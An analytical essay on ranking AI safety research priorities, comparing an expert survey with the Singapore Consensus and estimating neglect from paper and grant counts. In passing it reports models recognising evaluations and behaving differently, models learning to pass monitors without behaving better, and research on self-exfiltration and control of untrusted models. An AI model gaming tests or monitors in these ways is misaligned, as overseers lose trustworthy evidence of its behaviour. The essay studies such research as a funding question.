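A simpler correction, which Wainer calls Kelley's equation, needs only the published table. It places the best estimate of a true value between the observed value and the average of the group it comes from. The fewer the ratings, the closer the estimate should be to the average.

One way to do this is to give every area some imaginary raters who always answer with the overall average. Across the 76 areas, the average is 3.82 for importance and 3.53 for tractability. With four imaginary raters, the adjusted figure is:

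adjusted mean = (n × area's mean + 4 × overall average) ÷ (n + 4)

The number four comes from the importance ratings. The areas' means have a variance of about 0.43. If individual ratings have a variance of 1, the small number of raters would by itself produce about 0.18 of this, leaving 0.25 for real differences between areas. The right number of imaginary raters is the variance of individual ratings divided by the variance of real differences, or 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4.

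Forecasting new abilities received three ratings of 5, so its adjusted average is (3 × 5 + 4 × 3.82) ÷ 7 = 4.33. Its tractability falls from 4.25 to 3.89, and its promise score falls from 21.25 to 16.83.

| New rank | Research area | Adjusted score | Published rank | Raters for importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitoring LLM agents | 17.67 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | Detecting latent capabilities | 17.51 | 6 | 16 |
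| 3 | Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 16.83 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | Tests for scheming, deception, persuasion and situational awareness | 16.67 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | Evaluation methodology and metrics | 16.53 | 14 | 14 |
| 6 | Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | 16.50 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | Multi-agent security | 16.39 | 8 | 7 |
| 8 | CBRN evaluations | 16.21 | 2 | 3 |
| 9 | Cyber evaluations | 16.19 | 5 | 4 |
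| 10 | Safety and emergent abilities when AI agents interact | 16.07 | 11 | 7 |

Eight of the original top ten areas remain in the top ten, so the survey's general conclusion about evaluation and agents still holds. The top two areas now have 9 and 16 raters instead of three. Near the bottom, control theory falls to 75th because more people confirmed its low scores. Scores from third to tenth place differ by less than a point, so their order means little.

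The same calculation for tractability suggests that most of the apparent differences between areas could be noise. The areas' means have a variance of only 0.24, and the small number of raters would by itself produce about 0.19. Taken at face value, these figures imply using about 19 imaginary raters for tractability instead of four. The first four places would stay the same, but weapons and hacking tests would narrowly miss the top ten.

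Pulling every area towards the same average assumes that an area with few ratings is probably typical. One could instead pull each area towards the average of its own category, which would keep deep learning theory near the bottom. But a category's average may also reflect how strict its few raters were.

### When three people agree

The three ratings for the importance of forecasting new abilities were all 5s, so their variance is zero and the formula gives a standard error of zero, which understates the uncertainty. Even if only half of all qualified specialists would give the area a 5, three chosen at random would all give it a 5 one time in eight. The chance is higher if the three have similar training and worries, as people who pick the same category often do.

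Variance is a poor measure of agreement near the end of a scale, because a mean there limits how far the ratings can spread. If four raters average above 4 on a 1 to 5 scale, none of them can have answered 1, since one 1 and three 5s average exactly 4. *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners* (O'Neill, 2017) describes an index that allows for this by comparing the observed variance with the largest one possible at that mean. The index runs from −1 for maximum disagreement to 1 for perfect agreement.

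For importance, the index is 0.66 for detecting latent capabilities and −0.53 for verifiable architectures, which supports both the survey's clearest agreement and its sharpest split. On a five-point scale, the index needs at least four raters, and with four it can't be interpreted when the average is above 4. These limits rule out using it on the importance ratings of six of the survey's top ten areas. Monitoring agents and multi-agent security, which O'Brien and colleagues list among the areas with the strongest consensus, also have too high a mean for their number of raters. The specialists may well agree about these areas, but more of them would have to answer to establish that.

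All the areas in the survey's strongest-consensus list had at least six raters. O'Brien and colleagues may have excluded areas with fewer, which would have been sensible, but they don't mention such a rule.

### What to publish

Organisers should print a range of plausible ranks next to each score. *csranks* (2024), a free software package, calculates such ranges. In its example of countries' results in an international mathematics test, the United Kingdom's true rank could be anywhere from 7th to 23rd, while Colombia's is almost certainly 37th. Ranks are most uncertain in the middle of the ranking, where many scores are close together. Unlike the intervals in the table above, these ranges also allow for errors in the other countries' scores. A survey with three or four raters per area needs a method that doesn't rely on large samples, such as the one in *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence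 Sets* (2025).

A funder will probably find tiers easier to use than ranges. Kline, Rose and Walters (2023), in *A Discrimination Report Card*, graded 97 large American employers by how much less often they contacted applicants with distinctively Black names. They gave putting two firms in the wrong order four times the weight of putting them in the right order. Ordering a pair was therefore worthwhile only with at least 80 per cent confidence, and otherwise the firms should tie. This produced four grades, with about 5 per cent of all pairs in the wrong order. The grades lost detail, however, and were only loosely correlated with the firms' true ranks.

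By the same rule, monitoring agents and detecting latent capabilities belong in one tier, because the published figures give only about a 75 per cent chance that monitoring agents is really ahead. Monitoring agents is almost certainly ahead of verifiable architectures. A cautious top tier for the 2025 survey would contain areas whose whole interval lies above 13.5, the score of an area with average ratings on both scales. Five of the areas with published variances qualify: monitoring agents, detecting latent capabilities, multi-agent security, evaluation methodology, and validating interpretability methods. Others, such as the tests for deception, might also qualify if their variances were available.

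The most useful data to publish are the individual ratings, with each respondent's name replaced by a random code. Readers could then correct for strict raters, try another cut-off or check whether an average of 4 reflects agreement or a split. They could also draw a random sample of respondents a thousand times, keeping each person's answers together, and recalculate the ranking each time to see how much it changes. Heyard and colleagues put their panels' scores online. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* shares less detail, but lets readers see the full distribution of answers for each risk.

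O'Brien and colleagues could not simply do the same now, because they had told respondents they would publish aggregated and anonymised results. Next time, they could ask for permission on the first page of the questionnaire. In a category with three raters, a colleague might still recognise someone from their opinions, so the organisers should leave out written comments and personal details. For the 2025 survey, they could still publish the variance of every area and the number of people who chose each answer, at least where the group is large enough to protect respondents.

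## Comparing a survey ranking with the Singapore Consensus

Publishing the individual ratings would show how stable the 2025 ranking is, but not whether a different group of experts would have chosen the same priorities. The Singapore Consensus provides only a weak check on that, even though its contributors covered much the same research at about the same time. The two exercises share sources and probably people, and the Consensus covers so much that it would support many other rankings too.

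### How the contributors arrive at a text

The first edition of the *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) started from the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by 33 governments. It combined the report with research agendas and overviews from 13 other sources, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, UK AISI, and the teams led by Usman Anwar and Anka Reuel.

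A planning committee of eight, including Bengio, prepared a consultation draft and sent it to everyone due to attend a conference in Singapore. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part on 26 April 2025. The writers revised the draft several times in response to written and in-person comments.

The second edition began as an update of the first. All eight committee members stayed on, and six new members joined. Participants from 13 countries met on 18 and 19 May 2026, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out in July.

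In the Singapore Consensus, as in other consensus documents, adding a topic is easier than removing one. Tegmark and colleagues say they tried to include suggestions from academia, industry and civil society.

The 2026 contributors report a high level of agreement on priorities, but they say in their conclusion that not all of them agree on how to prioritise the objectives in the text. The agreement is therefore about which objectives belong on the list, and a funder would be wrong to cite it as agreement about their order.

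### From three parts to four

The Singapore Consensus (2025) has three parts. *Risk assessment* covers ways to find out how likely and severe a harm is. *Development* covers specifying how a system should behave, building it accordingly and verifying the result. *Control* covers monitoring a system after its release and intervening when something goes wrong.

In 2026 the Singapore Consensus added a fourth part, on *societal resilience*. Previously, the topic had a single paragraph at the end of the part on control, and separate pages covered tracking AI systems across society. The new part combines these subjects and adds institutions for AI agents, such as ways to identify an agent and trace its actions. The Consensus attributes the change to the growing number of incidents, which it says showed that prevention alone was not enough.

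They also call three groups of priorities critical in light of the past year:

- *Misuse.* Cyberattacks and sexual abuse images made with AI have increased sharply. New models have also raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent.
- *Open-weight models.* Anyone can download these models and remove their safeguards. The contributors estimate that such models trail the best closed ones by three to 12 months, depending on the ability in question.
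- *AI that resists oversight.* Some models recognise tests and behave differently in them. Developers also increasingly use AI to supervise AI, which makes it harder for people to understand whether the supervision works.

A separate note sorts the research by policy field, such as cyber misuse, child safety and mental health. It is the closest thing in the Consensus to a shortlist, but it lists about 35 priorities in seven fields. Funding each at $10 million would cost about $350 million, almost nine times what Open Philanthropy planned to spend in its 2025 call for proposals.

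### How to match the two lists

A matching table pairs the items of one list with those of another. The one below takes three groups of areas from the survey by O'Brien and colleagues: the published top 15, the important areas that $10 million might not advance, and the nine areas with the lowest scores. Each area gets one of three grades for each edition of the Consensus:

- *Clear* means that the text calls for essentially the same work.
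- *Partial* means that it calls for some of that work, or for closely related work with a different aim.
- *None* means that it has no recognisable counterpart.

Cyber evaluations have a clear match in both editions of the Singapore Consensus, because the object and the method are the same. The survey's description covers tests of a model's ability to understand, exploit or defend against security weaknesses. The 2025 text lists cyber skills among the dangerous abilities that researchers need to test for, and the 2026 text calls for harder tests of offensive cyber abilities.

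The table grades the survey's top-ranked area as a partial match with the Singapore Consensus, but the match is doubtful. The description respondents read covered forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow and finding scaling laws for particular tasks. The nearest passage in either edition of the Consensus is a list of ways to forecast AI's effects on society, which includes "predicting progress in AI capabilities". Forecasting abilities from model size is a way to predict such progress, so a generous reader would call the match clear. A strict reader would say the Consensus has no counterpart, because the passage doesn't mention scaling and the relevant phrase is only five words in a long text.

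Similar titles can refer to different research. The survey's area on "continuous monitoring, advanced threat detection, and incident response" is about catching intruders in an AI company's infrastructure. In the 2026 Consensus, incident response means how companies and governments prepare for and recover from harm that AI causes anywhere in society. Matching by title would pair the two, although they need different researchers. The word "control" is just as misleading, because it can refer to supervising a model that may be trying to escape, to the mathematics of steering physical systems, or to everything that happens after a model's release.

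### The matching table

The numbers in brackets refer to sections of the two texts. The table leaves out the 2026 companion report, which is about managing risks from AI agents rather than research priorities in general.

**The survey's published top 15**

| Rank | Research area | 2025 Consensus | 2026 Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | Partial (1.2) | Partial (1.3) |
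| 2 | CBRN evaluations | Clear (1.6) | Clear (1.1) |
| 3 | Tests for scheming, deception, persuasion and situational awareness | Clear (1.6, 1.7) | Clear (1.1, 1.4) |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of LLM agents | Clear (3.1) | Clear (3.1) |
| 5 | Cyber evaluations | Clear (1.6) | Clear (1.1) |
| 6 | Finding and dealing with latent or unmeasured capabilities | Clear (1.6) | Clear (1.1) |
| 7 | Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | Clear (2.3) | Clear (2.3) |
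| 8 | Multi-agent security | Partial (2.3) | Clear (2.2) |
| 9 | Quantifying cyber threats from advanced capabilities | Clear (1.2) | Clear (1.3) |
| 10 | Managing conflicts between different values | Clear (2.1) | Clear (2.1) |
| 11 | Safety and emergent abilities when AI agents interact | Clear (2.3) | Clear (2.2, 2.3) |
| 12 | Mechanistic understanding and limits of LLM reasoning | Partial (2.3) | Partial (2.3) |
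| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | Partial (2.3) | Clear (2.3) |
| 14 | Evaluation methodology and metrics | Clear (1.1, 1.5) | Clear (1.1) |
| 15 | Control mechanisms for untrusted models | Clear (3.1) | Clear (3.2) |

**Important but hard areas** (research on LLM reasoning also belongs here, but appears above)

| Rank | Research area | 2025 Consensus | 2026 Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
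| 23 | Confidential computing and environment isolation | Partial (1.3) | Clear (3.1) |
| 31 | Weight security and key management | Partial (3.1) | Partial (3.1) |
| 39 | Eliciting latent knowledge | Partial (2.2) | Partial (2.2) |
| 41 | Supply chain integrity and secure development | None | None |
| 44 | Access control and interface hardening | Partial (1.3, 3.1) | Partial (1.5) |
| 47 | Iterated distillation and amplification | Clear (3.1) | Clear (3.2) |
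| 52 | Detecting modified models or poisoned data | Partial (2.3, 3.2) | Partial (4.1) |
| 58 | Preventing model self-exfiltration | Clear (3.1) | Clear (3.2) |

**The nine lowest scores**

| Rank | Research area | 2025 Consensus | 2026 Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | Theoretical foundations of deep learning | None | None |
| 69 | Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | Partial (2.1) | Partial (2.1) |
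| 70 | Limits of transformers | None | None |
| 71 | Causal incentives | Partial (3.1) | None |
| 72 | Control theory applied to AI safety | Partial (3.1) | Partial (3) |
| 73 | Model robustness and oracle protection | Clear (2.2) | Partial (2.2) |
| 74 | Double descent and overparameterisation | None | None |
| 75 | Implicit bias of optimisation algorithms | None | None |
| 76 | Optimisation and loss landscape analysis | None | None |

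Other readers would grade some of these differently, especially the partial matches. Anyone who relies on such a table should have two people fill it in separately, then publish the passages behind each grade and the cases where they disagreed.

### Where the two exercises agree

The survey and the Singapore Consensus agree most clearly on tests for dangerous abilities. The survey's areas on weapons, deception, hacking and hidden abilities all have a clear counterpart in both editions. The 2026 Singapore Consensus states that better tests of this kind may be critical within months.

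By 2026, however, the problem had changed. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 often remarked that it seemed to be under evaluation. Apollo concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned. A funder who relied on the survey's scores and paid for more tests of the kind common in 2024 might therefore get unreliable results. The 2026 text is a better guide to what to ask applicants for, such as tests with fewer cues that they are tests.

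Agent monitoring, ranked fourth in the survey, also appears in both editions of the Singapore Consensus. The 2026 contributors want monitoring in real time, with a way to intervene while the agent is working. They also warn that if developers train a model using its monitor's verdicts, the model may learn to pass the monitor's checks without behaving better, which would make the monitor less reliable.

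The survey and the Singapore Consensus now agree more on groups of interacting agents. In 2025, the Consensus had little more than one paragraph on the subject, in its section on verification, built around self-driving cars that are safe among human drivers but not among each other. In 2026, it had a section on the design of such groups, a passage on attacking them to find their weaknesses, and a section on the institutions that agents will need. The survey's respondents had already rated all six of its multi-agent areas highly by March 2025.

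A similar change happened in interpretability. In 2025, Tegmark and colleagues mainly wanted techniques that could outperform methods that don't use the model's internals. A year later, the contributors described the main goal as finding out whether and how new techniques offer practical advantages. The survey's respondents had likewise ranked checking interpretability methods well above analysing features and circuits.

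Between the two editions, three grades in the table improved and two got worse. All three improvements were in areas that the survey's respondents rated above 4 for importance, and both declines were in areas with scores among the nine lowest. This is mildly encouraging for the survey, because a later text moving towards an earlier ranking is better evidence than an overlap between two lists. But there were only five changes, and events may explain some of them. AI agents spread quickly in 2025 and 2026, so the contributors would probably have written more about them anyway.

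### What only the Consensus stresses

Three subjects with a prominent place in the 2026 Consensus hardly appear in the survey.

The first is responding to incidents. The Singapore Consensus calls for companies and countries to report serious AI incidents to each other, as aircraft manufacturers share accident data. It also calls for worldwide screening of synthetic DNA orders and faster ways to repair vulnerable software. The survey left out most of this because it covered only work on a model or its immediate surroundings.

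The second is the safety of open-weight models. Several of the survey's areas are relevant, such as removing dangerous knowledge from a model, but respondents rated them without being told whether the weights would be public. This can matter a lot because a company that runs its own model can block requests with an outside filter, so it may not need to remove the knowledge, whereas anyone can switch the filter off once the weights are public.

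The third is harm to vulnerable users. The 2026 contributors ask for ways to measure and prevent sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm what users already believe, because chatbots have sometimes supported people's delusions or plans to harm themselves. They suggest testing new models on small groups before gradually widening access, as in clinical trials. They also want more research on removing a model's ability to produce sexual images of real people. The survey has an area on reducing harmful outputs, but too few people rated it.

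Part of this contrast is due to timing, since the survey closed 14 months before the 2026 meeting. The 2025 text helps separate changes over time from differences between the groups. It already covered open-weight models and incident response, so the survey omitted them mainly because of how O'Brien and colleagues drew up their list. The 2025 text mentioned users' mental health only briefly, so even a survey with a broader list might have missed it at that time.

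Not every problem in the Consensus mainly needs more research funding. On child safety, the 2026 Consensus describes the science as comparatively mature and says the main obstacle is a lack of common standards and adoption. It also says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. A funder worried about these harms might achieve more by helping companies adopt known safeguards than by paying for new ones.

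### Low in the survey but kept in the Consensus

The strongest conflict is over what a model learns during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The survey's area on limiting models' ability to perform harmful tasks, which covers measures taken at this stage, ranked 62nd. Only five people rated it, and they disagreed widely about its tractability. The 2026 contributors want developers to filter dangerous material out of the training data, which they call the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after a model's release.

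Newer evidence supports the contributors' view. In an experiment cited in the 2026 text, researchers removed documents related to biological hazards from a model's training data. The model was then more than ten times as resistant to learning the material later as models that were protected after training. The survey's respondents could not have known this result. A funder should give it more weight than a mean tractability rating of 2.80 from five people.

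The survey included unlearning in an area that ranked 67th, but the 2026 contributors list it as a priority for biological risks, abuse images and open-weight models. They also report that the best methods have withstood only a few hundred steps of retraining by someone determined to restore the knowledge. The two groups may not disagree much. The survey's respondents doubted that more money would bring progress soon, while the Consensus contributors kept the topic because a solution would be so useful. The Consensus doesn't score tractability separately, so such doubts appear only in its text.

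Much the same applies to formal verification, which means proving mathematically that systems are safe. It ranked 54th in the survey. The Singapore Consensus had two sections on it in 2025 and one in 2026. According to the 2026 section, current methods are neither common nor practical for the most advanced AI systems.

The 2026 text also dropped some topics without explanation. The 2025 edition had passages on preventing distillation, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its answers, and on corrigibility, the study of how to build a system that lets people change its goals or switch it off. Neither topic has its own passage in the main text of the 2026 edition. The contributors may have changed their minds, failed to agree or needed the space. A survey would at least have recorded whether respondents rated a topic low, disagreed about it or left it blank.

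### Why the two exercises are not independent

Agreement between two groups of experts is most convincing when they reached their views separately. The survey closed before the conference and its results came out afterwards, which rules out direct copying between the survey and the 2025 Consensus. However, the two exercises have much in common.

The survey and the Singapore Consensus both drew on the overviews by Anwar, Reuel and their colleagues, which helps explain why the two lists are so easy to match. For example, the clear match on conflicts between values may reflect Anwar's overview rather than two independent judgements that the topic belongs on the list.

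The overviews can't explain the survey's scores as easily, because neither ranked the topics, but the people involved might. At least six contributors to the 2025 Consensus, including Bengio, Stephen Casper and Dan Hendrycks, were first authors of the survey's example papers, so all six should have received the questionnaire, although nobody can tell whether they replied. O'Brien and colleagues also thank two other contributors, Buck Shlegeris and Nouha Dziri, for advice. The 2026 contributors include a researcher from IAPS, where three of the survey's authors worked.

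Even experts who took part in only one of the exercises may read the same papers and share the same worries. A simple formula gives an idea of how much this matters. If two equally accurate exercises make errors with a correlation of r, together they are worth

2 ÷ (1 + r)

independent exercises. With unrelated errors they count as two. With a correlation of 0.5 they count as 1.33, and with 0.8 as 1.11. Nobody knows the correlation between the survey and the Consensus, but it is unlikely to be close to zero.

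The 2026 edition isn't an independent check either, because it builds on the 2025 text and has many of the same contributors. Its main text cites a 2025 paper by O'Brien and others, but that paper is about filtering training data and is by a different team from the survey's.

### What a match with a broad text proves

Even if the two groups had nothing in common, the Consensus is so broad that it could give only limited support to the survey's ranking. All of the survey's top 15 areas have at least a partial match in the 2026 text, but we can't tell how meaningful this is without knowing how many matches a different top 15 would have had.

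The 15 areas ranked 53rd to 67th make a useful comparison. They are in the bottom third of the table, just above the nine lowest scores. Using the same grades for the 2026 text:

- Nine have a clear match: formal verification, interpretability foundations, peer incentives for AI agents, self-exfiltration, feature and circuit analysis, limiting harmful abilities, mechanism design, adversarial robustness, and targeted changes to a model's behaviour.
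- Three have a partial match: human-AI collaboration, recursive reward modelling and retrieval-augmented pretraining.
- Three have none: decision theory, embedded agency, and chips that compute on encrypted data.

| Survey areas | Clear | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Ranks 53 to 67 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Nine lowest scores | 0 | 3 | 6 |

If the survey's respondents had ranked these 15 areas highest instead, one could still have reported that 12 of them had support in the Consensus. The actual top 15 did somewhat better, but the difference could be luck. Randomly assigning the 22 clear matches among the 30 areas would give the top 15 at least 13 of them about one time in nine.

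Six of the nine lowest-scoring areas, though, have no counterpart in the 2026 text of the Consensus, including all four on the mathematical theory of deep learning. This suggests that the theory's low scores weren't just the result of three raters being strict.

A funder can learn more from an area's omission from a broad consensus text than from its inclusion. Suppose half of all research areas are good investments, and the text includes 95 per cent of the good ones and 75 per cent of the others. Inclusion then raises the chance that an area is good from 50 per cent to only 56 per cent (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.75)), while omission lowers it to 17 per cent (0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.25)).

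This reasoning works only if the contributors had no other reason to leave the area out. They excluded policy research by design, so its absence is not evidence that they thought it unimportant. The security of model weights may be another exception. The survey's respondents gave this work some of their highest scores for importance, yet the Consensus has little on it. The 2026 contributors describe research on managing AI risks as often in everyone's interest, "at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property". Protecting weights from foreign spies falls within such an area, and a meeting of rival countries is a poor place to plan it. I would not lower my estimate of the importance of weight security because of this thin coverage.

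### The case for a broad text

The Singapore Consensus was arguably never meant to rank priorities. Its 2026 contributors include people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, and from government institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea. They could all put their names to a broad text, but they could probably never have agreed on a top ten. Some might have withdrawn if their main concern had ranked 40th, which would have made the text less useful for starting joint work.

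In both editions of the Singapore Consensus, contributors speak for themselves and not for their employers, so no company or country has promised to fund or carry out the research. A civil servant who proposes a joint project with a rival country can still use the text to defend the proposal, by showing that respected scientists from both countries consider the subject worthwhile.

The Singapore Consensus also identifies research that rivals could share with little disadvantage to themselves, which the survey did not do. Examples include filters that keep weapons information out of training data, common reports on serious incidents, and hardware that proves a developer is keeping a promise without revealing the developer's secrets. The closest area in the survey to this last example, hardware-based monitoring and verification, ranked 49th, and respondents disagreed sharply about it. Nobody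 had asked them to consider whether it could make an international agreement possible. A foundation that wants to support such agreements would have good reason to fund the work despite its rank.

The organisers could keep the broad text and still find out what the participants would prioritise. Once everyone has accepted the wording, each participant could privately rate every section for importance and tractability. The 2026 main text has 21 sections, so this would take 42 answers, or perhaps half an hour. With 100 participants, each section could receive up to 100 ratings, far more than any area in the 2025 survey.

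Survey participants would not have to defend a position in public, and the organisers could publish only the combined results. If the participants agreed, the organisers could also publish separate averages for companies, governments and academics, or for different regions. Averages that revealed a gap between Chinese and American participants, like the one between rich and poorer countries in the newborn health exercise, would be awkward to publish, but they would show funders in both countries where a joint programme is most likely to have support.

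## Checking whether highly rated research is neglected

Neither the survey nor the Singapore Consensus shows how much work is already under way in each research area. Even so, O'Brien and colleagues call tests for dangerous capabilities "undercapitalized" relative to their importance. They name several organisations that already do this work, including large AI companies, the non-profits METR and Apollo Research, and government institutes in Britain and the United States. They don't estimate what these organisations spend, so a reader can't tell whether another $10 million would be a large or small addition.

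Some data did exist. Eight months earlier, IAPS, where three of the survey's authors worked, had published *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), which counted leading AI companies' safety papers. O'Brien and colleagues cite it as related work but don't compare it with their ratings.

A funder can estimate the current effort in an area by counting papers, grants or researchers. All three counts have large gaps, and they can give conflicting estimates.

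### Counting papers

Two recent projects sorted conference papers by research area. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a forum post, covers the 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences accepted from 2019 to mid-2026. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) covers 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025, drawn from the same three conferences and seven others on AI, language technology and AI ethics. Both projects used a language model to identify papers mainly about safety from their titles and abstracts, and to assign each of those papers to one area.

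Delaney and colleagues themselves sorted 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The table shows some of the areas from all three counts, with each area's share of the safety papers.

| Research area | Company papers, January 2022 to July 2024 | Three conferences, 2019 to mid-2026 | Ten conferences, 2020 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 19 (24%) | 657 (28%) | 761 (35%) |
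| Human feedback, alignment training and scalable oversight | 31 (39%) | 621 (27%) | 511 (23%) |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 (11%) | 55 (2%) | 11 (0.5%) |
| Monitoring | No separate category | 53 (2%) | 18 (0.8%) |
| Interacting AI agents | 0 | 45 (2%) | 19 (0.9%) |
| Control of untrusted models | 0 | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| Model organisms | 1 (1%) | 5 (0.2%) | 3 (0.1%) |
| All safety papers | 80 | 2,328 | 2,182 |

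Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour.

Interpretability has about a quarter to a third of the papers in every column, so the field as a whole is not neglected. The figures for small areas are much less certain. There are 55 papers on dangerous capabilities in the forum post and 11 in Silva and Oduro, even though the latter covers ten conferences, including the three in the forum post. Dates alone would explain the gap only if about 44 of the 55 papers came from 2026. A likelier explanation is that the two projects drew the category's boundaries differently. Silva and Oduro had a separate category for "harm and trustworthiness evaluations", with 91 papers, and the forum post did not. The overall totals are close, with safety making up 6.1 per cent of accepted papers in 2025 in one project and 6.4 per cent in the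 other.

Giving each paper a single area also distorts the figures for small areas. A paper that uses probes to monitor an agent has to count as either interpretability or monitoring. If a tenth of the interpretability papers were counted under monitoring instead, the forum post's figure for monitoring would more than double and Silva and Oduro's would rise fivefold. Interpretability would still be the largest area in both.

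Silva and Oduro had a second language model repeat part of the sorting. The two models agreed almost perfectly on which papers to consider at all. They agreed less often, in 85 per cent of cases, on whether safety or ethics was central to a paper, and much of that agreement would have happened by chance. The decision about centrality matters because it removed 990 of the 3,172 papers that had looked like safety research. One of the researchers then checked 34 of the disagreements and sided with the original model in 29, which is reassuring. But the published agreement figures don't cover how papers were assigned to research areas, which is what a funder would most want to check.

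Papers also appear long after the work begins. A team that won a grant in 2025 may not present its results until 2026 or 2027. But three-quarters of the safety papers in the forum post are from 2025 and 2026, and most of those came out after the survey closed. An area that was short of researchers in early 2025 may not be short of them now.

### What counts as safety

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University uses a much broader definition. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, or roughly 2 per cent of all AI research. The forum post has 215 for 2019 to 2023. Most of this gap probably comes from ETO's coverage of journals and other conferences, but the definition contributes too. The themes in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* include algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning.

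The share of papers counted as safety research depends on the definition, even within the same conferences. *Brainrot* (2026) puts safety at about 12 per cent of papers at leading conferences in 2025, roughly twice the share in the two counts above. A significant portion of the papers that *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviews are about safe reinforcement learning, in which machines such as robots learn by trial and error without doing damage. That subject falls into one of the survey's unranked categories.

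Paper counts can make an active research area look neglected because of how they define their categories. The survey's top-ranked area, forecasting new abilities, has no category of its own in either conference count. A classifier would probably label most papers on scaling laws as general machine learning. A funder who relied on these counts might conclude that hardly anyone works on forecasting, even though AI companies do.

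Fairness and privacy are widely studied, even though the survey lacked raters for them, and its organisers would have had plenty of specialists to invite. Silva and Oduro found 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination and 976 on privacy and surveillance, together more than all the safety papers they found.

Large fields can still neglect particular problems. Only 254 of the 69,290 papers focused on race, and none of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities. Some of the 254 found that filters and training methods meant to make models safer harm speakers of African American English. These papers nearly always presented the harm as an ethics problem. Silva and Oduro argue that the usual definition of safety determines whose harm counts as a catastrophe. Whether or not their whole argument is right, a funder searching for "safety" would find neither the problem nor the research on it.

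### What companies don't publish

Conference counts miss workshop papers, company reports and preprints, a limitation that *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) acknowledges in its own data. These omissions affect companies most. ETO's *AI safety* lists the ten companies with the most safety articles from 2019 to 2024. The list includes Bosch, the German engineering company, with 93 articles, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

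Delaney and colleagues' method, which included papers on the companies' own websites, gives a better picture of these firms, but it still misses research they didn't publish. A company may hold back a method that improves products as well as safety, because publishing it would help competitors. It may also keep a defence secret because attackers might defeat it more easily if they knew how it worked. Some teams don't want to spend time writing a paper. Delaney and colleagues think that robustness research, which aims to make models behave reliably even under attack, is especially likely to stay secret.

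They therefore also asked how much each area would help a company's reputation, its compliance with regulation and the usefulness of its products. Learning from human feedback makes chatbots more pleasant to use, which helps explain why 31 of the 80 papers were on that subject. Three areas had few or no papers and offered companies little reason to do more: interacting agents, model organisms, and safety by design, which includes formal proofs.

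Of these three, the survey's respondents rated research on interacting agents highest. All six areas on that topic ranked in the top 18, while model organisms ranked 22nd. Verifiable architectures and formal verification, the areas closest to safety by design, ranked 45th and 54th. Research on interacting agents was therefore the best candidate for outside funding at the time, because specialists rated it highly and companies were unlikely to pay for it.

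Part of the forecast no longer holds, because Anthropic has since published prominent work on model organisms, including a 2025 exercise in which teams tried to uncover a goal that colleagues had trained into a model. Companies' incentives to study interacting agents may also have changed, because they now sell agents that work in teams. There was little sign of this change as of March 2025. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found research on agents' safety and reliability "notably absent" from companies' papers, which concentrated on testing and alignment.

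Even published work is hard to attribute. According to the forum post, Google DeepMind led 42 safety papers but had at least one author on 107. A funder estimating how much safety research companies already do could use either figure.

### Counting grants

The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates what the main philanthropic funders give to AI safety. These are its figures for six of them.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
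|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |

Many of these figures are rough. The 2026 estimate for Longview is double what it had moved by June, and Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure covers only its public grants. Some money may be counted twice, because one funder can give through another and because OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences contribute to Britain's Alignment Project, a government fund for alignment research. But total giving appears to be growing so fast that a judgement about neglect from early 2025 could already be wrong.

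The bulletin doesn't divide the money by research area, and the totals aren't limited to technical research. The closest thing to a breakdown is the 2025 call for proposals by Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. It lists only the 21 areas where the funder wanted proposals. An equal split of the $40 million would give each area $1.9 million, but some areas may have received nothing because nobody submitted a good proposal.

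Counting grants would be a worse way to measure neglect than counting dollars. In 2025, Manifund, a platform for small grants, made 234 grants and Coefficient Giving made 226, but Coefficient Giving's were worth more than 60 times as much in total.

Many grants also pay for an organisation rather than a project. Open Philanthropy's public records show about $25 million in general support for Redwood Research between 2021 and 2023. Redwood is now best known for AI control, but it turned to control only in 2023, after working on other subjects that included interpretability and training models to withstand attacks. Counting the whole sum as funding for control would therefore be a mistake. Working out what the money paid for would require tracking which projects Redwood's staff worked on over time.

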